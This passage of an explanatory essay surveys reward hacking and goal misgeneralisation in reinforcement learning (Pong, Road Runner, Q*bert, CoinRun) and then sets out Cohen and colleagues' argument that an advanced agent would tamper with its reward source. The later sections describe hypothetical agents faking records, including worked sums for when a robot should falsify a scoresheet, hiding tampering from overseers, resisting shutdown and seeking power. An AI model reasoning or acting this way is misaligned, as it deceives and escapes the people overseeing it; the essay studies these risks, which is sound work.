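β measures how much the designer has confused reward with value. The intermediate stage has a true reward of −1 but a very high value, because the goal is one step away. With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, a β of just over 2% is enough to keep the agent at the intermediate stage permanently. By the theorem, the same happens for any fixed β above 0, provided M is large enough and ε small enough.

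This differs from the result about potentials, where the value of a situation was the ideal basis for extra rewards. A potential-based reward depends on changes in value, so an agent gains reward when it moves to a promising position and loses it again when it leaves. If the reward includes the value itself, the agent is rewarded for every step it spends in the promising position and has a reason to stay.

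This kind of confusion can arise when a reward is learned from people, one of the remedies OpenAI suggested after the boat race. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of play, and a program calculates a reward that would explain their choices. The calculation is based on the assumption that people prefer the clip with more reward, but someone may prefer a clip that ends in a good position because of what should happen next. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people choose between single moves in this way, with enough comparisons the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant.

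In a 2018 experiment, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key and complete the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. The level ends when the player completes it, so the agent could collect the reward for success only once, but it could collect the reward for being nearly there on every step. In Private Eye, an agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

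The theorem about β covers only the three-situation example, and the paper concedes that its exact definition of the confusion probably won't hold in real settings. The Atari cases therefore illustrate the idea but don't test the theorem. They do show that replacing a hand-written rule with human judgement doesn't necessarily remove the loop.

### Penalties that teach an agent not to play

Punishments can separate the reward from the intended goal too. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents to play Pong, in which two paddles knock a ball back and forth. Each agent had its own neural network, which estimated the value of each action from the screen images. In the ordinary game, an agent gets +1 for putting the ball past its opponent and −1 for missing it. In the cooperative version both agents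 got −1 whenever either of them lost the ball, because the researchers wanted them to keep it in play for as long as possible. They also tried rewards in between, always with −1 for missing the ball:

| Reward for getting the ball past the other player | Average hits per rally | Average frames before the next serve |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (ordinary game) | 7 | 114 |
| +0.5 | 7 | 148 |
| +0.25 | 4 | 276 |
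| 0 | 4 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6 | 433 |
| −1 (cooperative game) | 655 | 393 |

The cooperative agents became very good at keeping the ball in play. In some rallies, both moved to the top edge of the screen and sent the ball straight across, apparently without end. The average of 655 hits varies widely because it depends on how often a pair settled into this pattern.

The cooperative agents also stopped serving. After a point, the player who has just scored must press a button to put the ball back into play. The tests replaced 1% of the agents' moves with random ones, and serving was one of four possible actions, so a random serve would come about every 400 frames. The cooperative agents took 393 frames on average, about as long as if they never chose to serve. Agents also took about that long whenever scoring was unrewarded or penalized. Without the random moves, the games might have stopped.

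Never serving makes sense under the rule the agents were trained on, because an agent that never serves gets a return of 0. If it serves and the pair keeps the ball going for 300 steps before losing it, with γ at 0.99, the return is −0.99³⁰⁰, or about −0.05. Better play brings that number closer to 0 but never above it. The designers wanted long rallies, but their rule gave agents the same return for never launching the ball as for never missing it.

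Even in the ordinary game, the agents may have served promptly partly because they overestimated their returns. Accurate estimates would have given them less reason to hurry. Two equally good players should expect a return of about 0, since one's gain is the other's loss. But in most situations both networks predicted about 0.5, and the serving agent's estimate rose slightly as soon as it launched the ball. Tampuu and colleagues attribute the excess to a known bias in the learning method.

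A small penalty for each step, which designers often use to discourage dawdling, can make losing score higher than winning. Suppose a game takes away 1 point per step, gives 10 for a win and takes away 5 for dying, with no discounting. An agent that wins in 20 steps gets −20 + 10 = −10. If it dies on the first step, it gets −1 − 5 = −6, so training favours dying at once. Adding 1 to the reward for every step removes the step penalty and reverses the order, because winning now totals +10 and dying −5.

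The designer could instead increase the penalty for death. In this game a penalty above 9 would be enough, but if winning took 40 steps it would have to exceed 29. If the agent can safely do nothing, however, a very large penalty discourages it from playing. With no step penalty, 10 for a win and −100 for a death, an agent that would win 80% of the time can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 from playing, compared with 0 from standing still. Playing becomes worthwhile only when the agent wins more than about 91% of the time, and an agent that stands still is unlikely to reach that rate because it gets little practice.

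### Dying for points

An agent can learn to get itself killed because dying leads to more points, not only because it avoids a penalty. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that earns points by eating seed and by knocking out the coyote that chases it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) describe agents that learned to die at a precise moment near the end of the first level. Dying at that moment sent the bird back to repeat part of the level, where the agent could earn more points than on the second level.

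The second level takes a long time to master, and an agent that keeps returning to the first gets little practice at it, so it continues to score poorly there and go back. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum, a policy that is better than any small variation on it but worse than some quite different one, and they note that a human player would never get stuck there. The boat earned more reward under its own rule than it would have by racing, whereas the Road Runner agent was probably missing out on points in the long run as well as failing to advance.

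They also tried to stop the deaths on the first level with a penalty that exceeded the best return of any of their agents by 15,000, so no later points could make up for it. The agent died far less often than one trained without the penalty, but there was no sign that the deaths would stop altogether.

The researchers found the reason for a similar result in Pong. They declared the bottom of the screen off limits and penalised the agent for going near it. A safeguard intercepted forbidden moves, but the agent still received the penalty. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten as training continued. When the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its highest-rated move, it made no forbidden moves. An agent that has learned to avoid the penalty stops experiencing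 it, and further training on other situations gradually overwrites what it learned. It then has to make the mistake again to relearn how to avoid it.

Lists like this often include two other famous cases, although neither program learned by standard reinforcement learning. Tom Murphy's 2013 program for Nintendo games picked out numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise while a person played, and searched for button presses that would raise them. It played Tetris badly, and just before the blocks reached the top, it paused the game and left it paused.

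Another example is Q\*bert, an Atari game about hopping between platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy, which makes hundreds of random variations of a network, plays a game with each, and combines the highest scorers into the next version. One of the resulting agents stopped trying to complete the level. When an enemy came close, the agent jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the points for the kill earned it a new one, and it kept repeating the cycle.

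Another Q\*bert agent finished the first level and then made seemingly random jumps that triggered a bug. The platforms blinked, the second level never started, and the score climbed to nearly a million. But the same network scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in how they began. It had learned a sequence of moves that sometimes triggered the bug but didn't do so reliably from a slightly different start.

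### Following the points without pursuing the reward

These cases show that an agent can learn to score points at the expense of winning the game. OpenAI's description of the boat as putting "the acquisition of reward signals above other measures of success" goes further than its evidence. The boat steered towards three targets in a lagoon. It may have had no representation of points, or of the process that turned points into changes to its network. The targets could have been a visible feature of the game that had gone together with reward during training, like the lit lamps that the agent learned to walk towards.

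People disagree about whether behaviour like this should count as reward-seeking. The boat comes close to meeting Turner's looser definition, since it chose to score more points without finishing the race over finishing with fewer. The stricter definition requires that the boat represented its reward, which a high score can't establish.

The persistent mistakes in Pong are slight evidence against such a representation in agents of that period. An agent that represented a penalty larger than anything it could win, and chose its moves accordingly, should not keep drifting back towards the forbidden zone. But poor value estimates would explain the drift just as well.

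A more direct test on the boat would remove the points from the targets and award them for crossing a stretch of empty water instead. The researchers would first have to switch off the learning, and the boat would need a way to detect the change, such as a score display it had learned to read. If the boat kept circling the targets, it had been pursuing targets, but if it left for the empty water, that would be evidence that it had been pursuing points. OpenAI's article reports no such experiment.

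## CoinRun, where the trained agent ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin can be moved after training, which allows the kind of test that would have helped with the boat. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin always in the same place, then moved it and watched where the agents went. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, exactly as the designers intended.

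### A coin that was always at the end

The character starts at the left of the level and has to get past obstacles and monsters. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else changes the score. A generator lays out each level differently, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, and in every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

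After training, the agents reached the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agents avoided obstacles and monsters as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across ten training runs that started from different random numbers.

This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that got stuck or ran into monsters when the coin moved would have failed in a more ordinary way, by losing its skills.

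To make the distinction precise, the paper compares two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent is heading for some goal and one in which it is following a fixed set of reflexes. The researchers tested this on paths they had scripted in a 20×20 grid. A path that went straight to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that wandered at random until it met a familiar route had a probability of 0.07. This was a check on the definition, and the method quickly comes to require too much computation for a game like CoinRun.

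### How often the agent missed

An agent that ignores the coin still touches it whenever it happens to be in the way, so a bare success rate is hard to interpret. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them and missed it in about 41%. A crude policy that picked at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. In one level it jumped up and down against the end wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. (These rates are not comparable with those in Langosco and colleagues' chart, which used a different baseline.)

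Making the coin invisible gives a cleaner comparison. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this over 1,000 episodes with agents from ten training runs, and the average reward hardly changed. In Langosco and colleagues' version, the agents missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. The coin may therefore have attracted some agents a little, but much less than the end of the level did.

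### Why the reward could not settle it

In every training level, the same moves reached the coin and the end of the level, and earned 10 points. An agent aiming for either one would have produced the same record of screens, moves and rewards. In Bayesian terms, the record is equally likely under both aims, so only a prior preference can favor one over the other.

Once a network runs to the right and collects 10 points almost every time, little prediction error remains to correct, and the reward is the same whether the network is heading for the coin or the wall. What it has learned by then depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a particular network and training method to find some solutions more easily than others.

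Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn a substitute goal when it involves simpler features than the intended one, or when the agent achieves it more often. Running right meets the first condition, since right is the same direction in every level. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not measure how hard each goal is to learn.

Another of its experiments shows an inductive bias in a task where direction doesn't help the agent find the goal. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, it went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. The training reward fitted "find the yellow thing" and "find the line" equally well, but the agent had mostly learned to follow the colour.

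An agent can learn a different goal from the rewarded one even if the two don't match perfectly during training. In Keys and Chests, the agent walks through a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that went after every key did well. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display in the corner of the screen.

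In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent treated a means as an end because the designer had mistakenly rewarded an intermediate step. Here keys earned no reward, and the confusion arose in the network.

Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where agents gain 1 point for collecting an apple, lose 1 point for touching a monster, and get no points for shields, which protect against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period without monsters and didn't make this mistake.

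The same ambiguity can arise without rewards. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The examples fitted both the rule "ask for what you don't know" and the rule "always ask something first".

### Levels that tell the aims apart

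When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, agents ran past it much less often in the test. Randomizing more levels reduced this further. Ignoring the coin still lowered the training reward very little. If an agent that runs for the wall misses the coin in 41% of the randomized levels, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test, it loses on average 0.02 × 0.41 × 10 = 0.08 points per training level out of a possible 10.

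Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level also went for coins elsewhere. But in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large region before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's usual corner.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analysed when the wrong aim can survive such training. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong aim perfectly in it and still do badly at the right one. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong aim everywhere loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best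 may therefore produce this agent. Their theorem shows only that this can happen, and in CoinRun 2% of such levels was enough to make the mistake much rarer.

The proposed remedy is to choose levels by regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the return the agent actually gets. If the agent runs past a moved coin, its regret can be as high as 1, compared with 0 on an ordinary level. A procedure that searches for high regret will keep producing levels with moved coins until the agent learns to get the coin. If training brings the worst-case regret within a small margin of its minimum, the agent's return is within that margin of the best possible return on any mix of those levels.

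In the grid-world experiments, existing methods that approximate this were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced the wrong goal. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels and that the designers can train on them.

Armstrong and colleagues kept the original training levels and added unrewarded experience of the test levels. Their company's method compared images from 50 test levels with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose the coin, the agent trained on that reward in the test levels and reached the coin in 71.70% of new ones. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, without the person's choice, did so in 65.42%. Unlike the standard agent, both had practised on the new kind of level,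 which may explain some of the improvement.

### What the network had learned instead

"Reach the end" only approximates what the agents learned, because the two parts of their actor–critic design learned different things. The critic, which estimates values, learned to value being at the end wall, while the actor, which picks the moves, learned to move right. On a sample of 950 screens, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far.

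The critic estimates how much reward the agent will get. The actor kept running as that estimate fell, which is fairly direct evidence against reward-seeking in these agents.

The agent may barely have registered the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert when it was uncertain. It mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin.

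They then trained two helper programs on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. The helper given the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the agent's internal representation of the screen called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second helper seemed to rely on ledges, where coins often lay.

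Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. That may be too strong, since the second helper could have ignored a faint trace of the coin if it was of little use. When Langosco and colleagues mapped which pixels affected their critic's estimates, the coin occasionally showed up, though less clearly than the end wall.

### Reward as a third aim

Getting the reward, getting the coin and reaching the end wall are all goals that fit the training record equally well. The table shows the points that three skilled players would earn. The last column is for an imaginary test in which touching a crate, not the coin, earns points. The table assumes that each player touches the coin or the crate only if it aims for it.

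| What the player aims for | Training levels | Coin moved | Points moved to a crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end of the level | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The coin | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The reward, knowing what earns it | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Moving the coin can rule out the first player, but it can't tell the other two apart. As long as the reward rule is correct, the coin earns 10 points wherever it lies, so no variety of levels will separate the coin from the reward. Choosing levels by regret doesn't help either, because regret is measured in reward, and a player that always gets the reward has zero regret. To tell these two players apart, the designers would have to break the correct rule, and if they kept training while the crate gave the reward, they would teach the agent to abandon the coin.

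An unfinished appendix to the conference version of Langosco and colleagues' paper claims more broadly that no reward function can be identified from training for a system with general intelligence and strategic awareness. It breaks off before giving an argument. One possible argument is that pursuing the reward is consistent with every training record, whatever the reward rule was, if the agent knows enough to pursue it.

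The CoinRun agent did not know enough to learn to pursue reward as such, which requires some representation of the process that produces the reward and evidence about what that process currently rewards. The agent received only the pixels of the current screen and had no memory of earlier ones, so it couldn't notice that a coin had just earned points or that a wall had not. An agent that sought reward but wrongly believed that reaching the wall earned points would also have run past the coin, so the behaviour alone doesn't rule out reward-seeking. But nothing in the CoinRun agent's inputs would have let it form or correct such a belief.

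Giving an agent access to its reward doesn't ensure that it will pursue that reward. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing it for each wrong one. The agent received its past reward as an input. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than a random policy, even though its input showed the mounting losses. The partner had never been wrong in training, so the agent had lost nothing by following it without checking the reward.

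Shah and colleagues also imagine a much more knowledgeable system, a programming assistant that is rewarded in training when people accept its changes to a project. It learns from the internet that it is a trained network under human supervision. Its aim is to get people to click the "merge" button, and for a long time the best way to do that is to write useful code. Later it finds that it can steal money and bribe people to click. They call this story quite implausible as written.

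Even this system pursues the click, an event that leads to its reward. If the developers began scoring its work some other way, it might switch to whatever earned reward or keep pursuing the click. Tests like Højmark and colleagues' are possible because a language model can read about such a change.

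## The argument that a capable player will come to pursue the reward

The CoinRun agent couldn't learn to pursue its reward, because none of its inputs contained information about where the reward came from. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a far more capable agent would work out where its reward came from and then try to control the source. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He starts by assuming that the designers have a perfect measure of what they want, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a badly written rule like the one in the boat race.

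### The box and the camera

The measure is an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number is always correct and shows how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the digits in the camera's picture and passes them to the agent as its reward. The agent learns how its actions affect the reward and chooses actions that raise it.

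At least two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. The reward may equal the number on the box or the number the camera reads. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal hypothesis, because the box is further from the agent's computer than the camera. Both predict the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. But if someone holds a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera, the agent receives the number on the paper as its reward. An agent that tried this would find that the distal hypothesis was false.

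Cohen and colleagues say the problem is distinguishing a message from what it refers to. Designers send a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, and the agent must work out what. It may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward. No observation can refute that conclusion, because everything the agent learns about its goal arrives as a message of the same kind.

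Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that designers could avoid the problem by thinking harder about the rule for assigning reward. Here the rule is right, and the problem comes from the physical equipment that delivers the reward.

### What the agent has to be like

The first four of the paper's six assumptions imply that the agent will run a test like the one with the sheet of paper.

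The first assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that plays an unfamiliar video game 50 times and then moves on to another. To do well, it has to guess early what earns points, test its guesses, and use what it learns in the remaining rounds. A person in the agent's position would think of the camera, so on this assumption the agent does too.

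The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, including by considering what it could gain from finding out more. A test that takes little effort is worth making if the two hypotheses are about equally plausible and the agent has a long future ahead, but not if one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only five rewards remain.

The third condition is that the agent doesn't initially consider the intended hypothesis far more plausible than the other. Cohen thinks an ordinary chess program would fail this condition. "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a hypothesis that includes the planet Earth, a computer simulating a chess game and a physical record of the result. A chess program that planned rationally would therefore never investigate the more complex hypothesis.

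The fourth is that testing costs little. Cohen considers this very likely, because a brilliant agent can usually devise a cheap experiment.

### A player and its scoresheet

The argument applies to a game only if the player knows about more than the game. Suppose a robot plays chess at a club, where an official writes each result on a scoresheet and a program calculates the robot's reward from the sheet. The robot knows what pens and scoresheets are. It considers two hypotheses, that its reward depends on winning and that its reward depends on whatever is written on the sheet.

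Suppose the robot gives the scoresheet hypothesis a probability of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. After each game, it should take the probability of what happened if the scoresheet hypothesis is true, divide it by the probability if the victory hypothesis is true, and multiply the odds by the result. In an honestly recorded game the two probabilities are equal, so the robot multiplies by 1, and after a thousand such games the odds are still 1 to 9.

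Now suppose that the robot wins 60% of its games, 100 games remain, and each recorded win pays 1. It could use one game as a test by entering a win on the sheet without winning:

| Plan | Total if reward follows victory | Total if reward follows the scoresheet | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play all 100 games normally | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Test in one game, then act on the result | 59.4 | 100 | 63.46 |

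If reward follows victory, the test yields no reward and the robot averages 0.6 in each of the other 99 games. If reward follows the scoresheet, the test yields 1 and the robot can enter a win in every later game too. The expected total is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 59.4 = 63.46, which is 3.46 more than normal play. The robot risks 0.6 for a chance to gain 40, so the test is worthwhile whenever the probability that reward follows the scoresheet is above about 1.5%.

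A cleverer robot could test without giving up any reward. It would play normally until it lost a game and then write down a win. Under the victory hypothesis, it would get 0 for that game anyway. If it does this after every loss, its expected total is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64, and the attempt is worthwhile if there is any chance that the written result determines the reward.

These sums assume that the robot can reach the sheet, that its false entries always work, and that nobody notices or punishes it. If the one-game test had more than about a 5.5% chance of making the organisers stop all further games, the robot would do better to play normally. The example also leaves out discounting and includes only two hypotheses.

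The number of games left and the robot's skill make a large difference. The table shows how probable the scoresheet hypothesis must be before the one-game test pays:

| Games remaining | Player that wins 60% | Player that wins 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 95% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.015% | 1% |

A player that wins nearly every game has little to gain from a false entry. Becoming better at chess therefore weakens the motive to test, although becoming better at planning would make tests easier. The agent with the box is more like the weaker player, since the world is presumably far from the best it could be.

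### From winning to guarding the scoresheet

Suppose the false entry earns reward. This contradicts the victory hypothesis, so the robot drops it. From then on, it will win games only when winning is the easiest way to get a win onto the sheet, for example when the official is watching. Until the test, the robot behaved just like a player that cared about chess, but it was planning for reward all along. The test changed its belief about what reward depends on.

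If a false entry brings no reward, that doesn't show that the reward depends on victory. A second official may have watched the game and corrected the sheet, so the robot can consider the hypothesis that the reward depends on what the second official types. Some hypothesis of this kind will always be true, because however the club arranges things, some last physical step determines the number that reaches the robot. But the robot may have no way to reach that step.

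The paper's fifth assumption is that an agent with a rich enough set of possible actions can probably find a way to gain control of the world. The sixth and last is that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable opponent in any winnable contest. Cohen has in mind a contest between an agent trying to secure its reward and people trying to stop it.

An agent that only wanted numbers on a sheet would still have a reason to seek power. Suppose each false entry carries a 1% chance that the club will discover the fraud and shut the robot down. The robot can then expect about 100 more games. If it reduces the risk to 0.1%, it can expect about 1,000. Getting better at chess would not increase that number. Cohen extends this to an agent that is almost certain of maximal reward for the next million years. It would still reduce its chance of failure from one in a million to one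 in ten million if it could, even if that meant building defences against comets. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that the agent would compete with people for energy and leave none for growing food. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* concludes that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

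Cohen's interviewers suggested that the agent could alter its own code, or the place in memory where the reward arrives, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that it might do that as well. But people would notice that the agent had stopped working and switch it off, so it would still have to prevent them from interfering.

Much of this applies to other goals too. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* describes a robot that has to fetch coffee and resists being switched off because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. A player that cared only about winning would have the same reason to protect itself. Cohen accepts that an agent convinced of the box hypothesis might also seek power, but it would use that power to raise the true number, which by definition makes the world better. An agent convinced of the camera hypothesis would only protect the camera's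 view of a high number.

The argument that winning becomes a means to the reward doesn't need the fifth and sixth assumptions. A robot that makes false entries for a season without being caught already treats winning this way, though it hasn't taken over anything. Cohen doubts, however, that an agent of moderate ability would tamper visibly, since it would know that people would shut it down. On his account, good behaviour from such agents is weak evidence against the argument, which makes the argument hard to test.

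### Earlier and later versions

Interfering with one's own reward is often called wireheading, by analogy with a 1954 experiment described in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Olds and Milner placed an electrode in the pleasure centre of a rat's brain to increase its reward directly. According to the paper, there is no reason in principle why an advanced system designed to maximise reward couldn't do something similar to itself.

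Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* examined an agent that could rewrite its own inputs. They modelled it on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what an agent without practical limits would do.

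Every observation passes through what Ring and Orseau call a delusion box before it reaches the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program for the box to run on the incoming observation. At first, the box passes observations on unchanged. Since the reward is part of the observation, the agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the highest possible.

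Ring and Orseau calculate how sure the agent must be that the box exists before it will certainly use it. Let P be that probability and r̄ the average reward the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, because it gives a reward of 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent gets full reward whenever there is no box. The first exceeds the second when

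P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

With r̄ at 0.6, this gives about 71%. That is far above the 1.5% in the scoresheet example because the calculation makes the least favourable assumptions about using the box. The agent is therefore certain to use the box by then, but may do so sooner. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has already explored enough to know about the box. Cohen and colleagues give a reason why it would investigate.

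The same paper shows that agents with other goals can have the same problem. An agent whose goal is to see certain observations programs the box to display them. An agent that tries to predict its inputs makes the box produce a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing from data it made up. The reward-driven agent has an advantage over the first two because it can falsify the reward while keeping its other observations accurate.

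In a second version, the environment can destroy the agent by overwriting its code. Once the box is set to give a reward of 1 forever, the agent's total reward can fall only if the agent loses the code that keeps the box set that way. In the simple case that Ring and Orseau work out, the best policy for reward is therefore the same as the best policy for survival. They argue for this without giving a full proof, and expect it to hold more widely.

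In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a Go program that discovers where its reward comes from. This scenario is harder to bring about than the one with the robot at the chess club, because a Go program can only place stones on a board and would have to influence people through its moves to change its reward. Cohen sees the same difficulty in chess, where a program would need to send messages to onlookers by moving its pawns. In his 2017 talk *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell concluded more generally that an agent whose rewards come from a real environment will hijack the mechanism that generates them.

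In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) extended the concern to the general-purpose agents that leading AI companies are trying to build. They warn that unchecked agency in such systems could lead to an irreversible loss of human control. Their argument is broader than the one about cameras and scoresheets, and also covers misuse by people.

### Whether a capable player must reason about its reward

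Many existing players don't form hypotheses about their reward. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell points out that two popular kinds of reinforcement learner have no representation of their objective. One kind learns a value for each action, as the Pong agents did, and the other adjusts its policy directly. Neither can consider whether it has the right objective. AlphaZero does plan, but it is given the game's rules, and Cohen doesn't see it as a central example of the agents he is discussing.

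Cohen answers that such players will be limited in what they can do, because economically useful work in the real world requires an agent to learn, as it works, what it is supposed to achieve. Designers might build in this ability, or training might happen to produce it by favouring policies that do well. In a neural network, he expects it to be some internal computation that amounts to testing hypotheses.

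Some mathematical results support part of this. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of multi-step tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The better the agent performs, or the more complex the goals it can achieve, the more accurate the model has to be. The proof covered only agents that always act the same way in the same situation and can observe everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions.

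These theorems make it less plausible that a very general agent could know nothing about how its world works. But an outside observer can reconstruct the model by questioning the agent, so the theorems don't show that the agent uses it to weigh explicit hypotheses. They also don't establish whether the model includes the agent's reward. Similarly, an agent in Cohen's video games meets a new game every 50 rounds and has to work out what earns points in it, but it could succeed for years without considering how the points reach its training procedure.

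### Whether it would favour the intended reading

Cohen regards mistakes like the CoinRun agents' run for the wall as a failure to be open-minded. A rational agent that found the coin on the left would try whichever hypothesis about what earns reward it thought more plausible, and change its behaviour if no reward came. He notes that agents in such experiments may not see any reward during the test, in which case they could not learn that their hypothesis was wrong. But he expects agents that become certain of one hypothesis without evidence to be less capable as a result.

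This reply works well for mistakes that reduce reward. An agent convinced that reward lies on the right will do badly when it lies on the left, and further training can correct it. The reply works less well for the scoresheet. If the club always records results honestly, a robot convinced that reward follows victory loses no reward by believing this, so training gives it no incentive to consider other possibilities. It would miss out on reward only if it had an opportunity to make false entries.

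AIXI halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of length, so we can estimate how strong a built-in preference for the victory hypothesis would have to be to deter the robot from testing. In the scoresheet example, the one-game test is worthwhile when the odds on the scoresheet hypothesis exceed 1.5 divided by the number of games remaining. With 100 games left, the victory hypothesis would have to be 7 bits shorter, which would make it 128 times as likely as the scoresheet hypothesis. With a million games left, it would have to be 20 bits shorter, which is less than three characters of text.

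A chess program that models only chess is safe by this measure, because describing the Earth and its computers takes far more than 20 bits. Cohen argues that the extra description is short for an agent whose work already requires it to model computers and cameras. Its model already contains the box and the camera, and the two hypotheses differ only in which of them the reward depends on. It is an open question whether trained neural networks favour the same kinds of hypotheses as AIXI. They might favour the intended hypothesis much more strongly than description length suggests, or they might favour the other one.

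One interviewer asked whether designers could teach the difference by covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent to ignore the resulting rewards. Cohen replied that the designers would need some signal for this, such as a button. The agent could then hypothesize that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. That hypothesis fits all the evidence and still gives the agent a reason to interfere with the camera when nobody is pressing the button. But it is a little longer than the earlier hypothesis, and Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether designers could add enough complications of this kind to make the agent ignore such hypotheses.

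### Whether reward is what it plans for

In the scoresheet example, the robot plans for reward from the start, and the only question is what it believes reward depends on. Critics object that training an agent with reward need not make it pursue reward. Alex Turner praised Russell's account of wireheading in a review on his website, TurnTrout, but later added a note describing as a misconception the idea that reward functions specify an agent's goals.

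Cohen thinks part of this disagreement is about words. He would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while a critic would say that it just wants to win. He considers these two descriptions of the same thing if the program is completely certain. He prefers his own because it draws attention to how strong a built-in preference the program needs to stay certain.

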